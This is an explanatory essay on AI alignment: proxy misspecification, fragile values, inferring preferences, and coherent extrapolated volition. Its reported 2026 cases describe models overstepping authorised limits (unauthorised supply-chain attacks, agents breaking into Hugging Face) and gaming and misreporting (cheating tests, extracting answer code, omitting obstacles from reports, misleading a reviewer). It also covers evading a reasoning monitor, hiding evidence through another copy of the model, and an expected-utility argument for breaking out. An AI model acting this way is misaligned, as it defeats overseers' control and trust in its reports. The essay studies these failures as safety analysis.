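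An AI might also come to value resources for their own sake, and a small mistake in specifying its reward can be enough to cause this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that receives a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, after which it has to spend a long time in an ordinary state. Its designers' proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent at a useful stepping stone. If each round trip to the real goal takes 1,000 steps, the trips yield about M/1,000 per step. Waiting at the stepping stone yields fifty times as much, so the agent stays there and never uses it to reach the goal.

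### Keeping "diamond" fixed when physics changes

A method that works for arbitrary goals has to be able to make an AI care about things in the world. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to do this with rewards and sensory data, and that these can at best aim a system at the rewards and data themselves. In his example, two people teach an AI to fetch strawberries. One holds objects up to its webcam, and the other presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The goals "strawberries" and "whatever makes that person press the button" fit the training equally well. An AI that learned to pursue button presses might study the person's psychology and ignore the strawberries.

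Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He assumed the agent had vast computing power, and he chose diamond because it seems to have an exact physical definition, with the amount measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal avoids the difficulties of defining human values, but leaves the problem of connecting the definition to the AI's model of the world.

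*Ontology identification* works through this problem with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be producing its sensory data. Even if one of these programs contains a perfect model of the world, there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. People could reward AIXI for seeing diamonds, but then it would have a reason to take over its webcam and show itself pictures of them.

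Its programmers could instead allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of atoms, and label every carbon atom with a 6. The utility function would count the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. Suppose these programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. When the AI runs experiments that reveal the parts of an atom, none of its permitted hypotheses can describe them directly. The simplest permitted hypothesis that fits the results is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the webcam. The AI would then try to make diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer, and its behaviour in the real world would be unpredictable.

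A person would simply decide that a carbon atom had turned out to be a nucleus with six protons and some electrons. *Ontology identification* calls this step "utility rebinding" and offers no formula for it. The step isn't purely factual. Carbon-14 also has six protons but carries two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and physics can't settle whether a diamond made of it should count. Similarly, anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities also decides, perhaps without meaning to, whether chimpanzees are people. The AI could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would first have to work out what "programmers" refers to in the new physics.

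An AI could run into this problem long before it discovered any new physics, even though physicists may never again revise their theories so drastically. A realistic AI would model an aeroplane's wings as wings, and model atoms only when it was doing chemistry. The problem could arise because it would keep finding more efficient ways to represent things.

One proposed solution is to make the AI explain the world in a language where diamond is a natural category. People could then look through its categories and pick the one they mean. Neural networks offer some hope, because they learn many human categories without anyone designing the language. Chemists also kept the concept of diamond when they learned about the nucleus, so the extreme failure of the atomic AI is not inevitable. Engineers would still have to find the right category inside the network, make it the system's goal, and keep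 it the goal as the network learned more.

### Complex and fragile value

Human values are much harder to define than diamond. Yudkowsky argues that they are complex, meaning that people care about many different things and no short formula produces them all. He also argues that they are fragile. If a powerful system optimised the world for a slightly inaccurate description of human values, he thinks the result would have little value by the standard of an accurate one.

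*Value is Fragile* (2009) imagines an AI that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Every moment would be excellent, but most people would consider such a future a terrible waste.

Complexity doesn't imply fragility. A long recipe usually still works without a pinch of salt. People with somewhat different values can live together happily, but none of them has the power to remake the world around their own values. The claim that values are fragile is therefore about what happens under strong optimisation, and researchers have tried to work out mathematically when it is true.

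### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about. True utility, U, and a cost, C, both rise with each attribute. Only states where C is at most zero are possible, so people can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute has a minimum value. An AI maximises a proxy for U that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

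If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute its proxy ignores will be at its minimum, because otherwise the AI could give up more of that attribute to get more of one the proxy counts. People may care only slightly about what they lose, so this isn't necessarily a disaster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for conditions that guarantee harm. Their condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the states with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ *u* form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. They proved that this condition holds exactly when, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, true utility will end up no higher than that level if an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

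They also give conditions that are easier to check and are enough to make the set compact. U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. The cost of each attribute must rise at a rate of at least some fixed amount. The extra utility per unit of cost must never increase as people get more of the attribute, and must shrink towards zero.

For example, suppose people have 10 units of resources to divide between *a* and *b*, and that

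U = ln a + ln b, where a + b = 10

The proxy is *a* alone. If the AI starts at *a* = 1, true utility is 2.20. It rises to 3.22 at *a* = 5, and anyone who watched only this far would have thought the proxy was working. People would like the AI to stop there, but the proxy keeps rising, so the AI carries on. True utility is back at 2.20 when *a* = 9, drops to about −0.01 when *a* = 9.9, and falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

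Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. If all four matter equally, the best total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that counts only revenue and engagement would push both to about 7.07. The total would be about 14.1 if the other two could fall no lower than zero, and could be much lower if the system could make the community actively unhappy.

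Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. If *b* in the example can't fall below 2, the AI ends at *a* = 8, where U is 2.77, so people are better off than at *a* = 1. Compactness implies only that a proxy would do harm if the minimum were low enough, and it may not be. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though a proxy can still lead to poor results under such a function. Neth suggests looking at the best possible states instead. If none of them has all the ignored attributes at their minimum, an AI that drives those attributes to their minimum must miss the best outcome. This condition covers more cases but gives less information about how bad the result will be.

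In this model, any gain on the proxy would be a real gain if the AI could leave every ignored attribute unchanged, but its makers would have to protect things they had failed to list. Alternatively, people could keep changing the proxy. In the example, they would tell the AI to increase *a* until it reached 5, and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeated corrections can guarantee improvement, provided the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also still be able to correct the AI.

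### Proxies that include everything

A proxy can include everything people care about and still lead to a bad outcome, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently from people. If there is a bad state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind will be highest there. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant using a proxy that rises with both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. The AI could spend its whole budget on cheap ingredients and serve as many awful meals as possible.

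In the example with *a* and *b*, a large error in the weights does little harm, but an error in the shape of the function can do a lot. An AI that maximises 2 ln a + ln b gives *a* twice the weight it should, yet it chooses *a* = 6.67 and U is 3.10, only slightly below the best possible 3.22. If the AI instead maximises 1.01a + b, it puts everything into *a*, and true utility falls without limit. The weights in this proxy are almost equal, but it doesn't reflect that each extra unit of *a* is worth less than the last.

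Testing an AI's values more thoroughly doesn't remove the possibility of disaster either. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, which people prefer to leave straight. If both are set to turn, two trains crash. An AI might agree with people about three of the four settings but assign its highest value to the crash. Cross and colleagues proved that, in a world that varies continuously, a proxy for the true values can have any accuracy short of perfection and still rate the worst state highest. They construct it by adding a very thin spike to the true values at that state. Random tests almost never find the spike, but a strong enough optimiser does.

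This shows only that such a proxy can exist, and training might never produce it. Cross and colleagues call their construction unnatural, and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the tests are strict. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, which makes a carefully placed spike seem unlikely, but they can't calculate its probability.

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information people would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe. In their model, it is at least the amount needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of safe outcomes people must list before the list includes one the AI can reach. They estimate that this could be millions or billions of terabytes for an AI that writes and runs a company's software. But their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They consider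 a limited form of generalisation and argue that it wouldn't help much. People, however, generalise about value constantly, as when someone who learns that a blackout in Leeds would be bad infers that one in Bradford would be bad too.

Limiting the AI's power also helps in this model. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, even a little information about what people want can lead to better results than doing nothing useful, as long as the AI doesn't optimise too hard. The same imperfect proxy may therefore be fine for a weak system but disastrous for a strong one.

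### Why behaviour doesn't reveal people's goals

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't show what people value, even with a preference for simple explanations. If they're right, having an AI watch what people do isn't enough to avoid having to describe human values.

Suppose a man says he wants to lose weight but eats cake every night. He may value his health but have little self-control. He may value cake more and be acting sensibly. He could even hate cake and be so bad at getting what he wants that he always does the opposite. All three explanations predict that he will eat the cake.

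To put this formally, let R be a person's goals and let *p* be the way they turn goals into behaviour, including all their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Now define *p′* as the way of acting that does with any set of goals what *p* would do with the opposite goals. Then

p′(−R) = p(R)

The two explanations predict the same actions, but one reverses everything the person values. More observations can't show which is right, and neither can a preference for simpler explanations, because reversing the goals makes the explanation only slightly longer. That preference may even favour the wrong explanation, since "He is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does" is much shorter than an accurate account of human weakness.

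People nevertheless work out one another's goals all the time by assuming, for example, that regret is often a sign of a mistake and that people rarely want to be in pain. Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves room for learning values using such assumptions, but it shows that somebody has to supply them, and deciding what counts as a mistake is partly a judgement about value.

A language model may pick up these assumptions from human writing, where people often explain, excuse and criticise what others do. Writing is also behaviour, so the model could still learn the wrong assumptions. But the existence of absurd explanations for people's behaviour gives little reason to think a model will adopt one, just as it doesn't stop children from learning what their parents want.

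### Concepts that nobody wrote down

The main reply to all these results is that modern AI doesn't depend on definitions. Nobody has defined fairness, but a model that has learned from a huge amount of human writing can often tell a fair rule from an unfair one. It can also consider things its trainers would have forgotten to list. If so, goals that are hard to formalise might still be fairly easy to teach.

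The AI's concept of the goal also has to remain accurate when the AI optimises for it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that learns what a burrito is from fresh burritos, labelled as burritos, and stale ones, labelled as something else. If it then makes whatever best fits the concept, it might produce something far fresher than any real burrito, or a strange object whose appearance makes people certain that it is a burrito. He suggests drawing the boundary narrowly around the examples, so that an AI that has seen 3, 5, 13 and 19 might settle on "primes between 3 and 19" rather than "odd numbers". A narrow boundary works for making another burrito, but it could rule out good constitutions or good futures unlike any in the past.

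The commenter who favoured machine learning doubted that an AI could correctly extend the concept of a burrito to new cases by itself. He was more optimistic if people had a process that could identify a burrito, given enough time. The AI could then learn which objects would definitely pass and stick to those. A proof checker is such a process for theorems. Nobody has one for the long-run future, though proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition try to define one.

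Human feedback is not a reliable substitute. Yudkowsky points out that people make systematic errors, so the best predictor of their ratings must predict those errors too. An AI that maximised the ratings would look for cases where people approve of the wrong thing. Even an AI that understood fairness perfectly might not have it as a goal. Soares thinks that if a model answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions, this is little evidence either way about how hard alignment is. The dispute over what GPT-4 showed is largely about whether he is right.

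If the concept is slightly wrong, people need to be able to correct the AI when they notice, but an open-ended goal gives the AI a strong reason to stop them. This makes a good long-run future a much harder target than either diamond or a fair constitution. Yudkowsky sees two approaches and expects both to fail with present methods. One is to give the AI exactly the right goal, which he considers far too complicated to get right on the first try. The other is to build an AI that accepts correction even though its goal is wrong. He considers this less hopeless, but thinks accepting correction conflicts with the AI's reasons to keep control.

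## What current systems show about scope and about tasks that are hard to check

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could answer most moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. MIRI's writers had warned for years that human values are hard to specify, so some people thought those writers should now admit that alignment was easier than they had expected. Matthew Barnett made this case in detail in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

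Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His argument was about value identification, which he took to mean producing a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary person would. An AI that merely understands values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 rates outcomes when asked. Barnett thought this put GPT-4 on the path to an adequate solution. He pointed out that in 2016 Soares had said it was no easy task to extract preferences safely from a model of a person.

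Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because people have to get everything they want into the AI's preferences, and nobody has a reliable way to get even something simple into them. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be necessary but were never the main difficulty. As Soares remembered the older arguments, an AI could work out human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and the hard part was making it care. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well before it could match humans at science, and that this changed some of their views.

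Another participant, trying to explain where the two sides differed, said that human values may be complicated, but an AI's makers can now refer to them with a very short instruction, which is to ask GPT what is good. Somebody replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison is a little unfair because a language model inside an AI, unlike a stranger on the phone, could see everything the AI was considering, but the AI would still have to act on the answer.

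A further objection is that GPT-4's grasp of values is good news about its goals only if it made the right goal easier to learn compared with the wrong ones. Describing "what people want" might take 1,000 bits in a weak model and only 200 in a strong one that already has most of the concepts. But if "whatever earns approval" goes from 900 bits to 100, it is still 100 bits simpler, and training that favours simple goals still favours it.

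Barnett expected AIs to soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people can, and he offered to bet on it. He also didn't expect them to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks. Yudkowsky's position allows for AIs with excellent moral judgement, so better answers to moral questions can't settle the argument. But it implies that an AI could know people would object to an action and take it anyway. One commenter asked how anybody could tell whether GPT-4 prefers something or only predicts it. By 2026, AI agents were doing jobs that lasted hours or days, and evaluators could at least see whether the agents kept to limits they had understood.

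### Cheating on tasks that have an end

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there were over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR summarises such tests as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat.

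| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

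Each of these tasks is bounded, because somebody specified what the software had to do and a test checks whether it does it. The model's shortcuts passed the test without completing the task, much like the robot that held its block so that it looked to the camera as if it were in the slot. A model that copies the expected answer avoids most of the work, whereas the broom did too much. An end point is therefore useful only if the AI can't reach it without doing the task.

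A case in July 2026 looked more like the broom. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym with about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what happened for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's summary of their findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title as the report, adds that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats.

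Nothing about that motive is open-ended. The earlier example of the data centre suggested that a bounded goal gives an AI little reason to overstep, but the AI in that example already had a 99% chance of success. Suppose instead that it has a 10% chance if it stays within its limits and a 90% chance if it breaks out, and that being caught means certain failure. With probability *p* of being caught:

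EU(stay within limits) = 0.1

EU(break out) = (1 − p) × 0.9

Breaking out is better as long as *p* is below about 89%. Nobody has shown that the agents were maximising anything in this sense, but the calculation suggests that a bounded task can give an agent a strong motive to break out if the task is very difficult. Soares's "easy" problem involves this kind of task.

### Knowing a limit and crossing it

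The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more directly whether models stay within scope, meaning the set of actions a user has authorised. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI put GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, through simulated cybersecurity scenarios before its release. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra kept attacking after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

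AISI also found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Yudkowsky's position allows for a model that understands a limit and still breaks it. The finding also counts somewhat against Barnett's prediction about cauldron-like tasks, although security tests involve attacking things in a way that those tasks don't.

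AISI switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards for these tests and noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. If so, "harmless" was a correct judgement, though the model still broke its instructions. The tests counted completed attacks, and a more skilful model completes more of the attacks it attempts, so some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect skill rather than willingness.

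OpenAI ran into similar trouble with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September 2026 it shelved the planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The press accounts give no failure rates, so it is hard to say how serious the problem was, though it was serious enough for OpenAI to hold back the model.

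The same model was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a job is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The broom's effort penalty required a similar balance. An agent that has learned to persist may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get past.

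Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the deception and reward correct behaviour in training. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of its tests, in which the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI evidently judged the model safe enough to release, though it had not fixed these omissions.

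In October, OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, to put faithfulness to human intent first. Models are now supposed to understand what people intend and value rather than follow instructions literally. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the document and is exploring new training methods to help them internalise it. This partly vindicates both sides of the dispute over GPT-4. OpenAI can state its aims in ordinary language and expect a model to follow the meaning, which would not have helped with the AI in MIRI's older examples. But it still has to find a way to make the model act on those aims reliably.

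### Research that no program can score

AI has improved extremely fast at mathematics where a program can check the answer. In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best AI solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Errors in the original problems may have lowered the first score a little, but they can't explain most of the rise.

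Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research that no program can score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works with tables of data meets data unlike what it was built for. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model usage, rented processors and web access. The researchers behind each question then graded the agent's paper as they would grade a conference submission.

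They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing all but one of the technical faults they met. Nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But the agents' judgement was weak. They started with hypotheses much like the original authors' own, dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, and ended up with less interesting claims. In the second study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

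The agents could also have other AIs review their drafts. These reviews caught many of the faults that the authors later found, and across fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They rarely redesigned an experiment, and neither agent started again. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress, because developers could train agents to satisfy it. But both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether their reviewer could distinguish good papers from bad ones or would have rejected anything. Training would also reward agents for exploiting the reviewer's mistakes, as it does with any proxy.

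These agents treated their limits very differently from the agents in ExploitGym. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper look better. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Both also stopped early, using less than half of their model budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent that maximised its chance of acceptance would have kept working until the deadline, so the simple model of the broom describes these agents badly.

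Two rejected papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Most human submissions to good conferences are rejected too, and NeurIPS experiments found that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if different reviewers judged them. But both graders were confident in their verdicts, and a second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same faults. That agent used its whole model budget in just over two days, so not every agent stopped early.

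The difficulty of checking the work may not explain the whole gap between these results and those in mathematics. A six-day project is much longer than a single problem, and GPT-6 Astra is a newer model than Opus 4.8. A closer comparison would give the same model the same sort of research, but with a score to improve.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran an experiment much like this. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would make small language models less prone to ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

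The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* results and takes the *n*th root. If a method closed 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score would be the cube root of 0.064, or 0.4. If the last figure were zero, the overall score would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

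The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they did not eliminate sycophancy. In two comparisons, the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. For each of the seven failures these researchers worked on, the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results. So the model that had shown poor judgement in open-ended research could make progress without much judgement of its own when it had a score to guide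 it.

Some of the ten targets were easier to check than others. It is fairly easy to see whether a model has complied with a harmful request. It is harder to say whether it sought power for no good reason, and some of the benchmarks are graded by another language model. But in every case people had already decided what counted as a failure and built tests for it. The agents didn't have to do this themselves, though it is much of the difficulty of a hard-to-formalise goal.

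The benchmarks were still only proxies, but they remained reasonably good ones when the agents optimised for several of them. When the agents improved their score on only one, the gains didn't carry over to other tests, as the earlier results about incomplete proxies would suggest. Chen and colleagues also checked the best methods with Petri, an automated audit that holds longer conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure.

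In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, with all ten failures as targets. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This suggests that the method can work on a more capable model than the one doing the research. But this was a single early study, and the same audit was used to guide the search and to score the result.

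The agents cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and most were attempts to resubmit the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Eight involved misleading the reviewer that approved each method. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating, but they say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

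### What cheating less would prove

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this much, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI shared incidents with METR that included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR had agreed to let OpenAI review its post before publication, but says the review changed none of its conclusions.

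Later models make this worry more pressing. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. A superintelligence that almost never cheated in tests might have trustworthy goals, or it might be good at recognising tests. Today's high rates of cheating don't show that a superintelligence would cheat either, since developers may find training that stops it.

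People could also still stop all of these systems. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent that should have been working offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later. That was soon enough for this agent, but we can infer little from it about how much time people would have with a superintelligence.

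The rejected research papers are an even weaker guide, because a superintelligence would by definition have the judgement that these agents lacked. Its research might be excellent, but people would have to be able to tell. Kirgis and colleagues could rely on graders who had spent months on the same questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI-produced alignment research could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AIs notice. The same could happen with an answer to "what should the future look like?", and nobody has an answer they could confidently check it against.

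## Giving a system a procedure for finding out what we would want

Soares's idea is to aim an AGI at a procedure for finding out what humans value, rather than at a list of values. This is an example of what Bostrom called indirect normativity. According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, the procedure might refer to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Roughly, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, as long as their wishes agreed.

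Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, objected to the usual alternative of giving an AI a short list of moral principles. Suppose human psychology has 245 drives and engineers copy ten of them into an AI. The AI would ignore the other 235, and might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. A list also provides no way to recover if its writers chose badly. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and tell it to maximise glorious deaths in battle.

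The Greeks would have needed a general description of what counts as moral progress, for example changing your mind because you learned a fact or heard an argument you hadn't considered. Letting the AI's values drift wouldn't have helped, because not every change is an improvement. Asking it what people would believe in a thousand years wouldn't have worked either, because the AI would affect the answer and civilisation might have gone badly wrong by then.

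### What each clause adds

Yudkowsky describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his *volition*, which is for box B because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Somebody who handed him box A and saw no problem wouldn't really be helping him.

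The clause "knew more" covers this case. "Thought faster" covers cases where Fred has the facts but hasn't thought enough. For example, he might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would show him a much simpler way.

CEV also asks what people would want if they were "more the people we wished we were", and here extrapolated wishes can contradict present ones. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, and explains that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people. An AI that could read Fred's mind might go through the following steps:

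1. It finds that Fred simply hates Steve and invented the explanation afterwards.
2. It finds that Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to be free of hatred one day.
3. It predicts that this hope would grow stronger over the years, even as Fred gave up other beliefs.
4. It works out what Fred would want with less hatred, and finds that he would be horrified by his earlier plan.

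Fred wants Steve dead, but his extrapolated volition is for Steve to live. The AI sides with one part of Fred against another. Yudkowsky justifies this by saying that Fred himself takes that side when he thinks about who he wants to be.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" is included because people don't form their values alone, so the extrapolation has to include how they would influence one another. The last two clauses apply the method to itself. Fred can wish that the AI leave some of his desires out of the calculation, and humanity can wish to replace the whole procedure with another.

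### Acting only where wishes cohere

An extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict, which Yudkowsky calls spread. Or Fred might refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't, which Yudkowsky calls muddle. He uses a third term, distance, for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred today. Fred would agree at once that he wanted box B, but might find the wishes of a vastly wiser Fred incomprehensible.

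Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions clearly agree and few strongly disagree. This isn't a majority vote, since Yudkowsky says a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but suppose the minority cares ten times as much and the AI multiplies numbers by strength:

majority = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

minority = 0.1 × 10 = 1

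The minority wins. A small group that cared deeply about animals could therefore protect them from a majority that was nearly indifferent.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. For example, if our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, that may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

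If people never agree about pizza toppings but do agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, the AI should prevent that outcome and not interfere with pizza toppings. If an extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, Arbital advises suspecting the method. But designers can't safely keep trying new methods until they like the result, because the first method to produce a result they liked would probably be the first whose flaws they couldn't see.

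The harder cases are disputes that people care about and can't each settle for themselves, such as what to do with distant galaxies. One idea, which comes from Bostrom, is a parliament in which each view has delegates who bargain. Bargaining needs a starting point, meaning what happens if the delegates can't agree, and in the original version a random delegate became dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives terrible power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everybody else, which is 100 times as bad as the future an ordinary dictator would create is good. An ordinary person's expected utility if the talks fail is:

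EU(no deal) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

A future worth nothing to ordinary people is better than that, so the 1% could demand every resource in return for not creating hell. In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

Yudkowsky intended CEV as a first step rather than a permanent government. Its first act might be to write a constitution, or a better procedure, and then disappear, so its programmers would only have to design it well enough for it to find its own mistakes. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that the rules about agreement might not belong in the first step at all, because a system that has to compromise on everything can hardly ever stop doing so.

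### Whose wishes

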